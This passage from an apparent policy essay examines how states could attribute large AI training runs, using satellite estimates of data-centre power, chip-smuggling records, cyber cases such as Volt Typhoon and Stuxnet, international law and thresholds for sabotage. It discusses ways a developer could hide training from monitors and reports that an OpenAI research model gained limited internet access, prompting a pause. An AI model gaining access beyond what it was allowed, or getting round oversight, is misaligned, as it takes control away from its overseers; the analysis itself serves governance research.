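There are also far more small sites than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A team that inspected one a day would need one to four years to visit those above 10 MW and 27 to 82 years to visit all those above 0.1 MW. Deliberate concealment makes the search harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the largest would be difficult to hide.

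### What satellites have shown about named data centres

Most AI data centres have their cooling equipment outside or on the roof, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate the computers' electricity use from the number and size of the fans. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Where Epoch AI had other values for comparison, its estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of those values. It had adjusted its formula partly to fit those cases, so errors at new sites may well be larger. More broadly, it calculates that an estimate will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time.

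Several kinds of evidence can narrow the range of estimates for a site's power. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power each building could draw, based on company statements, chips and cooling equipment. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Four of the eight buildings seemed to be operating in an image from March 2026, so Epoch AI estimated about 600 MW for the site.

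Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is a better test, because a foreign government might have to investigate such a site without the owner's help. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows the site from the first land clearing in October 2023. In March 2026 one new building had cooling towers, but no vapour was visible above them and a crane still stood over the roof. By 12 May colour streaks in the image showed that some of the fans were turning, and cars were parked outside, so Epoch AI concluded that the building was operating. It put the power of the whole site's computers at 170 MW by August, within a factor of 1.4 (about 120 to 240 MW).

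Satellite evidence can also correct a boast. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, his company's data centre in Tennessee, was the industry's first gigawatt-scale cluster, according to Komersant's *Musk’s company is the first in the world to exceed the 1*. A few days earlier Epoch AI had estimated the power of the site's computers at 239 MW. Even if the true figure was 1.4 times that, and cooling and other equipment added 40 percent, the site would have drawn less than half a gigawatt. Musk may have counted equipment that wasn't yet running.

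Analysts sometimes misread satellite images. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings show no obvious cooling fans, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to interpret an image, which makes its judgements harder for others to repeat.

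Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing power on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Many of the missing sites are smaller, or are in countries where local authorities don't put building permits online, so they aren't necessarily secret.

### Following the chips

Investigators have been better at discovering that chips are missing than at finding out where they went. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia checked the company's sites, it counted the equivalent of only about 86,000. American prosecutors have also accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed many of them on to China.

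Public allegations of smuggling covered almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in about 660,000, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected, and Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10 to 80 percent plausible. Even the low end of the interval would be enough for nearly three clusters of 100,000. But some resellers described orders of only 200 or 300 chips, so many of the chips are probably scattered among small buyers.

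The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries, which American rules generally allow. A developer can train a large model on rented chips without importing any.

The owners of openly sold chips are easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips, or 78 percent, to specific companies. They expect that further work could trace all but about a million of the rest.

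Chip records also help identify which chips a data center uses. Satellite images of its fans can indicate how much heat the building gives off, but not which chips produce it. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger uses Huawei chips and that its 170 MW therefore supports 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* describes a Memphis site whose Nvidia chips provide about 70 percent more computing power per megawatt. With those chips, Horinger could have the same fans and about 138,000 H100-equivalents. There is no sign that it does, but the example shows why a photograph couldn't have settled whether DeepSeek held banned Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia.

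### What the footprint leaves out

Cooling equipment looks much the same whether the computers it cools are training a model or answering customers' questions. TechNode (2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the plans, DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia and use them to run its models rather than train new ones. Satellites will be able to show whether DeepSeek finishes the building, but probably not whether it also trains models there.

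A big site can also complete a small job without noticeably changing its electricity use. A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the draft treaty's limit for new training in about seven hours, and the treaty's lower limit for further training of an existing model in about 42 minutes. Fine-tuning a model to design weapons could be done in that time. A company that set thousands of copies of a model to work on AI research could likewise reassign chips already busy with other work.

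Better algorithms and chips reduce a training run's footprint. If developers learned to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the operations, the 290-day run would need 14 MW instead of 140, and a second improvement of the same size would bring it down to 1.4 MW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the yearly improvement in chips' performance per watt at a factor of about 1.6, which alone would cut the power needed about tenfold in five years. So far developers have mostly used such gains to train larger models, but someone who wanted to hide could use them to train at a smaller site.

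Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that a developer could also split a run among many small sites, at a higher cost. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that inspections and other checks would very probably expose such an operation. That may be right under the treaty MIRI envisions, but without a treaty, inspectors would have no right to enter a foreign site.

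Serious events inside a company may leave no trace outside it. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Outsiders learned of this from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* that November. In August, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had also disclosed an earlier pause, a two-week stop to reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) on the latest models OpenAI meant to release.

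A satellite would have been little help in either case. OpenAI rents much of its computing power from companies that have other customers, and OpenAI can use idle chips for other work. Even if some cooling fans had slowed down, the cause might have been maintenance, a power shortage or cool weather.

The company's own records are far more precise. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had designed new monitoring tools to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they have to pause the run. OpenAI can therefore reconstruct such an event almost minute by minute, while an outsider may not know that it happened. After an intrusion, the victim has the logs and usually wants to find the culprit, whereas the logs of a training run belong to the developer under investigation.

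### Observability and AI deterrence

These gaps matter for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the proposal to deter a rush to build superintelligence by threatening sabotage. In an August 2025 article in AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons a state might overlook a dangerous project or mistake harmless work for one.

Arnold argues that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable measures of progress, because a new algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data could matter just as much. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised that it had achieved so much with comparatively little infrastructure. Observers could also overestimate a country that stockpiles chips, since it may only be preparing a national cloud service. Hendrycks and Khoja answer critics by pointing out that frontier development requires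 billions of dollars' worth of hardware. DeepSeek's later plans partly support them, because the company now wants a gigawatt-scale data centre. Hardware can therefore narrow the list of suspects, but it can't show which of them is about to make a breakthrough.

Progress might also come too suddenly for rivals to follow. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, fully automated AI research would take months or years to produce superintelligence. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, agrees that a rival would probably notice progress at that speed, but says an unexpected leap in algorithms might surprise it. Those months would mainly help a rival with sources inside the company, because daily photographs of a data centre wouldn't show that AI systems had taken over the research.

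Arnold also argues that monitoring is difficult because there are so many places to watch. At least a dozen laboratories in the United States are developing frontier models, some of them at several sites. Hendrycks and Khoja consider security at most laboratories so lax that a well-resourced state can find out what the laboratories are doing. Arnold agrees about the American ones but thinks Chinese laboratories are much harder to infiltrate, so China may learn more than the United States does. Delaney notes that supporters of this kind of deterrence might want laboratories to stop short of the strictest protection so that rivals could still observe them, but weaker security would also make the models' weights easier to steal.

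Arnold also warns that spying could provoke a crisis. Someone who breaks into a laboratory to check its progress can also steal its methods, and the laboratory's government can't easily tell which the spy came for. A government might also spread false information to make its programme look less advanced. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead to a rash attack, but argue that any race for superintelligence carries this risk, whether or not states adopt their proposal. That is a fair reason to prefer their proposal to an unrestrained race, but it doesn't help a state identify the project it is supposed to deter.

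### Site, owner, user and dangerous property

Attributing a training run involves identifying where it is taking place, who owns the chips, who is using them and what makes the work dangerous. These judgements assume that the investigator has public evidence but no spy or informant.

| What the investigator wants to know | Run of 10^27 operations | Run of 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| The site | Usually possible to find | Seldom possible without a tip |
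| The owner of the chips | Usually possible to identify | Often possible once the site is known |
| The user | Often unclear unless the companies disclose it | Usually unclear |
| The dangerous property | Rarely visible from outside | Almost never visible from outside |

The clearest advantage of attributing AI development over attributing hacking is that ownership is easier to trace. Somebody has to buy the land for a data centre, apply for permits and order the chips, usually under a real company's name. But an investigator can't assume that the owner comes from the country where the data centre is. Weijers, Veld and Baker studied 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48 percent of them, weighted by investment. They call this an initial estimate because they had only public data.

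The company using a data center may not be the one that owns it. Crusoe built Stargate Abilene, Oracle owns the computing hardware and OpenAI uses it. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 1, but in May 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement to use all the site's capacity. The building didn't have to change, so anyone relying on photographs could have kept attributing the work there to SpaceXAI. Both arrangements are public because the companies disclosed them, but Epoch AI warns that many others are secret.

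An investigator who can obtain the owner's records is still better off than one tracing a hacker's rented server. Renting 100,000 chips for ten months is too expensive to charge to a stolen credit card, so the owner will have a contract, a payment history and probably engineers who have met the customer. The customer might be a shell company, but someone has to give it a very large amount of money. A tenant who needs 1,000 chips for a month can hide much more easily among the owner's other customers.

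Danger is the hardest of the four to establish, and size is a poor measure of it. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the largest site today will have only about a tenth of the computing power of the largest site in two years, so a size that seems alarming now will soon be ordinary. Wildeford and Delaney write that a rival may be unable to judge how threatening an AI system is even when its developer works in the open. Investigators of an intrusion can usually see the harm and have to find the culprit, whereas investigators of a large training run may know the owner's name and address but need test results, internal documents or a witness to show that anything is wrong.

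## Attributing a project under way rather than a completed attack

With an unfinished AI project, a government has to judge what the model will be able to do and how its owner means to use it, and may have to choose a response before anyone can know either. Cyber investigators seldom have to make such forecasts, because they usually start work after the damage is done.

### What a completed attack supplies

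After NotPetya, investigators had thousands of infected computers to examine and a date to work backwards from. Victims could count their losses, which gave governments some idea of what response would be proportionate. The targets were mainly Ukrainian, which suggested a motive.

An AI project under way may supply none of this. Nobody has been harmed yet, so there is no victim to share its logs, and the developer holds the best records. MiniMax's campaign, which Anthropic caught while it was still active, was an exception. There is also no single event to explain, because training, testing and fine-tuning go on for months. A developer can change a model's purpose during that time without changing anything at the site, so a finding that was correct in March may be wrong by June. Because the damage is only predicted, two analysts can agree on every fact about a project and still disagree about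 whether anyone has done something worth attributing.

An unfinished project has some advantages for investigators. They can still observe the physical signs of training, staff may still talk, and the developer can still answer questions. Evidence tends to improve as the project goes on, but the time left to prevent harm shrinks, so a government that waits for the best evidence may act too late.

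### Why a quiet project gives so little away

*Deterring Cyber Coercion* (Blagden, 2020) defines coercion as harming someone to change their behaviour, and points out that it can work only if the victim learns what change the attacker wants. From that demand, the victim also learns something the attacker values, and can threaten it without knowing who the attacker is. If one NATO country anonymously attacked Russia, for example, Russia could retaliate against an interest that all NATO countries share, which would harm the attacker along with the others.

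Stuxnet carried no explicit demand, but Iran could see that its makers wanted to slow the Iranian nuclear programme. That pointed to the United States, Israel or one of their allies. Blagden thinks Iran then retaliated against several of the suspects, through attacks on American banks and the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012 and through its allies Hezbollah and Hamas.

An attacker could exploit this reasoning by staging an attack that seems to serve someone else. Blagden proposes checking whether the apparent beneficiary gives up the gain, since a guilty state would be reluctant to do so. That test is sensible when the gain is a political concession, but it doesn't work when the gain can't be reversed, as with a destroyed centrifuge.

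The developer of a secret AI project makes no demands. Blagden excludes secret spying from the argument for a similar reason, because something that must stay undiscovered can't be used to coerce anyone. The spy's purpose becomes clear only when the stolen information is used, as when China used stolen data on the American F-35 fighter in its own aircraft. The owner of a dangerous model might likewise reveal its purpose by threatening someone with it, but by then it would be too late to stop the project.

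Knowing that the owner wants a more capable model doesn't help either, because almost every AI developer wants one, and a government couldn't sensibly punish them all when its own companies are among them. The argument works best against a state that boasts about an unfinished project to gain influence, but fails against one that hopes to surprise its rivals with a finished model. Those rivals probably fear the second kind of project most.

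### Volt Typhoon: judging a purpose before any damage

The closest cyber case is Volt Typhoon, a group that broke into American infrastructure and then did very little. In May 2023 Microsoft and the Five Eyes governments publicly attributed the intrusions to a Chinese state-sponsored group, although no one had lost power or water. But Microsoft's *Volt Typhoon targets US critical infrastructure with living-off-the-land techniques* expresses only "moderate confidence" that the hackers were preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

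By February 2024, American agencies had high confidence that the group was positioning itself to disrupt infrastructure. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* explains why. The hackers had chosen water, energy, transport and communications organisations, a pattern that didn't fit ordinary spying. Once inside, they explored the network and stole passwords but did little else. They returned over several years to maintain their access. At one victim, they had probably copied the password database from three servers over four years. At another, they had reached one control system and could have moved on to a second.

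A spy would normally want documents, so this behaviour is much more likely from someone preparing for sabotage. It doesn't show that China had decided to sabotage anything, because a military may prepare an option it never uses. Only the American agencies made the high-confidence judgement, though partners in four other countries joined the publication. Canada's cyber agency thought the direct threat to Canadian infrastructure was probably lower than the threat to American infrastructure.

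CISA reported signs that the hackers had been inside some networks for at least five years. They would therefore have entered by early 2019, more than two years before the mid-2021 start date Microsoft gave and at least four years before the first public attribution.

Some support for the American view came from a meeting in Geneva in December 2024. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes the Chinese remarks there as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". The American delegation took them as an admission and a warning not to intervene over Taiwan. The Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* says Chinese officials had usually blamed a criminal group or accused the United States of inventing things.

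If the Americans understood the remarks correctly, the episode fits Blagden's argument well. China couldn't threaten anyone with access it kept secret, but it could once the United States had found that access, and the threat revealed what China wanted. The threat doesn't settle why the hackers broke in years earlier. Ferren, Segal and Doshi, in *The Cyber Gap*, think China's hacking serves both peacetime leverage and wartime disruption. Bamber and Shelley (2026), in *Major Cyber Incident*, still call Volt Typhoon an espionage campaign, though they report the assessment that it was preparing for disruption.

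Volt Typhoon kept operating after it was named. In October 2026, Kapko reported in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* that researchers at the telecoms company Lumen had notified hundreds of victims. The hackers were routing their traffic through chains of hacked devices that they could rebuild in under two minutes.

Even this case was easier to attribute than an AI project would be. Breaking into a water company is objectionable whatever the intruder plans to do next. The choice of target also helps show the intruder's purpose, whereas a training run has no target from which to infer one.

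### Iraq: the right suspect and the wrong programme

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq was continuing, and in some areas expanding, its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. The agencies already knew who would be responsible for any such programmes, but they had to judge whether the programmes existed. After the invasion of March 2003, investigators found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear weapons programme. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been wrong in almost all of their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

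One of the main clues was Iraq's attempt to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA believed they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Specialists at the US Energy Department thought they were more likely for artillery rockets, because their dimensions matched those of a rocket Iraq already made. Iraq had tried to hide the purchases, but sanctions gave it a reason to do so either way. AI chips are ambiguous in the same way, and a developer that smuggles them has to be secretive even if it only wants to build an AI office assistant.

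The analysts also remembered that they had underestimated Iraq's nuclear work before the 1991 Gulf War. They tended to treat missing evidence as a sign of good concealment. Between November 2002 and March 2003, UN inspectors made hundreds of inspections without finding an active programme, and the analysts ought to have treated this as strong evidence against one.

Suppose an agency is 90 percent sure that a programme exists and expects thorough inspections to expose a real one 80 percent of the time. Inspectors would then find nothing 20 percent of the time if the programme existed and every time if it didn't. Finding nothing therefore multiplies the odds by 0.2, from 9:1 to 1.8:1, which lowers the probability to 64 percent. A second, independent round of equal quality that also found nothing would lower it to 26 percent. An analyst who assumes perfect concealment would stay at 90 percent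 however many inspections found nothing.

Iraq's own conduct made the mistake easier. American investigators later concluded that Saddam Hussein had left it unclear whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in order to deter Iran. An AI developer might also look more dangerous than it is if it exaggerates its progress to impress investors or refuses visitors to protect trade secrets.

### When a state is legally responsible

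A state commits an internationally wrongful act only if the conduct is legally attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, gives the standard statement of these rules in its *Report on the work of its fifty-third session* (2001).

If an army or a ministry trains a model, the work is the state's own conduct. A company's work is generally not, unless the company exercises governmental authority or acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice held that the contra rebels' general dependence on American support in Nicaragua was not enough to attribute their acts to the United States. Subsidies and cheap electricity alone would therefore not make a company's training run the state's conduct. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later applied a looser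 test of "overall control", but that too required more than money and equipment.

A state can also adopt private conduct afterwards, as Iran did when it endorsed the militants who had seized the American embassy in Tehran. The International Law Commission says approval alone isn't enough, so a president's praise for a company's new model doesn't make the state legally responsible for it.

No general rule of international law forbids states from training powerful AI models, so even perfect proof that an army had trained one usually wouldn't show a wrongful act. A treaty limiting computation could change that, but only for the states that joined it.

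The breach matters because it can justify countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that become lawful when they respond to another state's wrongful act. Disabling a foreign server might be one. The International Law Commission (2001) says in its draft commentary that the earlier wrongful act must actually have happened, and that a state which misjudges this acts "at its peril". A countermeasure must aim to make the other state comply, not to punish it. Banks notes in *The Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution* that even a reasonable mistake about who was responsible makes the response unlawful. But if a state waits for certainty, its countermeasure may come so late that it looks like punishment. This is less of a problem when the project is still under way.

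A government that feared an AI catastrophe might instead plead necessity, which doesn't require anyone to have broken a rule. It would have to show that acting was the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril", and that it hadn't seriously harmed another state's essential interests. The danger from a project years from completion would hardly count as imminent. The International Law Commission writes that the plea isn't meant to cover the use of force, so it wouldn't excuse a missile strike. A state that contributed to the danger can't plead necessity either, which might exclude any country racing to build the same kind of AI.

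### What a duty of care might add

Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable care that activities on its territory don't harm other states. It would make attribution easier, because an accuser would only have to show that the government could have supervised a company's work and failed to, not that it had directed the company. The easiest thing to establish about a large data centre is usually whose territory it is on.

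It is unsettled whether such a duty covers AI. According to Just Security, international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow the development of AI agents, and Coco and Dias (2023) examine duties of this kind for AI technologies in *‘Handle with Care’*. Some states, including Estonia, Finland and France, consider due diligence binding in cyberspace, but others haven't agreed. Tran (2026) finds in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that scholars have done too little work on who should answer for AI harms that cross borders.

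How much care a state must take would depend on factors including what it knows about the risk, how much control it has and how severe the harm could be (Besson, 2023, *Due diligence in international law*). A private warning could therefore have legal force, since a government that has received it can no longer say it didn't know. The severity of the harm could also raise the standard. The International Court of Justice required "stringent" diligence in its climate opinion, according to a University of Auckland commentary.

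Under the commission's rules, however, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. A government could let a company train a dangerous model without breaching that duty until the model did harm. Duties to take particular precautions would close that gap, because a state can breach them before any harm occurs. The commission's separate articles on hazardous activities, also from 2001, require states to authorise such work in advance, assess its risks and notify countries it might affect. They cover even activities with a low probability of disaster. But the United Nations General Assembly has only taken note of them, and they apply only to harm from physical consequences, so they might not cover a model that empties foreign bank accounts.

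### How probable does the danger have to be?

Since proof will rarely be complete, a government needs some idea of how much doubt it can accept. Let p be the probability that a project is dangerous, C1 the cost of acting against a harmless project, and C2 the cost of failing to act against a dangerous one. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C1, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × C2. Acting is better when

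p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1

which means when

p > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

If C1 is 1 and C2 is 4, the threshold is 1 ÷ 5, or 20 percent. A government whose estimate is above that should act even if it thinks the project is probably harmless, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect.

The formula becomes a problem when someone claims that C2 is enormous. If C2 is 99 times C1, the threshold falls to 1 percent, and if it is a million times C1, the threshold is about one in a million. Human extinction is a large enough loss to push the threshold almost to zero. Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly argued in late 2001 that the United States should respond to even a 1 percent chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. That goes further than the formula, which justifies acting at 1 percent only if acting wrongly does comparatively little harm, a condition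 the war in Iraq did not meet.

A very low threshold could make everyone less safe. Suppose there are 50 large AI projects, and a government gives each a 2 percent chance of being dangerous. If it sabotages every project above a 1 percent threshold, it will sabotage all 50, though it expects only one to be dangerous. Obeying the rules would no longer protect developers, so they would all have good reason to hide their work or strike first. MIRI warns that deep uncertainty about AI might encourage worst-case thinking and pre-emptive attacks, but also thinks it might make some leaders more cautious.

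Nobody can reliably tell a 1 percent danger from a 0.1 percent one, so with a threshold that low, whoever makes the guess effectively makes the decision. But a huge C2 may be accurate, and critics can't dismiss it just because it leads to an uncomfortable answer. A better reply is to estimate the rest of the formula as carefully. Bombing a nuclear power's data centre could start a war, so C1 may be enormous as well. If C1 is half of C2, the threshold is 33 percent.

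C2 should also include only the loss that acting would have prevented. MIRI argues that sabotage would probably only delay an AI project, noting that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. If C1 is 1 and sabotage would prevent a tenth of a loss of 99, C2 falls from 99 to 9.9 and the threshold rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent.

### A private inquiry, a public accusation or sabotage

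Each response has its own evidence threshold, so a government can have enough evidence to ask a question but far too little to attack. The loss figures in this table are invented, and C2 is again the loss that the response would prevent.

| Response | C1 | C2 | Better than doing nothing | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private inquiry | 1 | 9 | Above 10% | 10–60% |
| Public accusation | 10 | 15 | Above 40% | 60–84% |
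| Sabotage | 90 | 30 | Above 75% | Above 84% |

The last column is stricter because a government that can still ask privately has a less damaging alternative to accusation. At a 50 percent probability of danger, an accusation is better than silence but worse than a private inquiry.

The government can make an inquiry if it has a reason for concern and someone to ask, who can simply be the owner of the building. A refusal would be weak evidence of danger. If 95 percent of dangerous projects and 70 percent of harmless ones would turn inspectors away, a refusal would raise the probability of danger from 20 percent to only 25 percent. Agreement would be much stronger evidence, lowering the probability to 4 percent, provided the developer can't stage what the inspectors see.

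A public accusation should name the responsible party and the rule or danger at issue, and give evidence that others can test. The law does not require this, and Banks notes that states are free to take "unfriendly" but lawful steps, including protests and many economic sanctions. A government could therefore refuse to sell chips to a suspect project without proving a breach, unless a treaty obliges it to sell them.

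Sabotage requires the most proof, and the proof must cover more questions. The saboteur must identify the right site, have strong evidence of danger and know something about who else uses the same chips, since a shared data centre may also serve hospitals. It also needs reason to believe the attack would work. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both countries continued at a slower pace. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then pursued nuclear weapons in secret on a larger scale.

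Legal experts whom Banks cites want more confidence when the alleged breach is graver, because a graver breach permits a stronger response. But they expect less evidence from a state that must immediately stop a devastating operation than from one facing a nuisance. In the formula, a harsher response raises C1 and a worse threat raises C2.

Some useful responses hardly depend on attribution. In early 2024 American authorities disrupted a network of hacked routers that Volt Typhoon was using. The disruption was worth doing whether the hackers were planning sabotage or only spying, and it carried little risk of harming an innocent party in China. A government worried about a foreign model's hacking abilities can likewise repair its own networks before it knows whether the model is dangerous.
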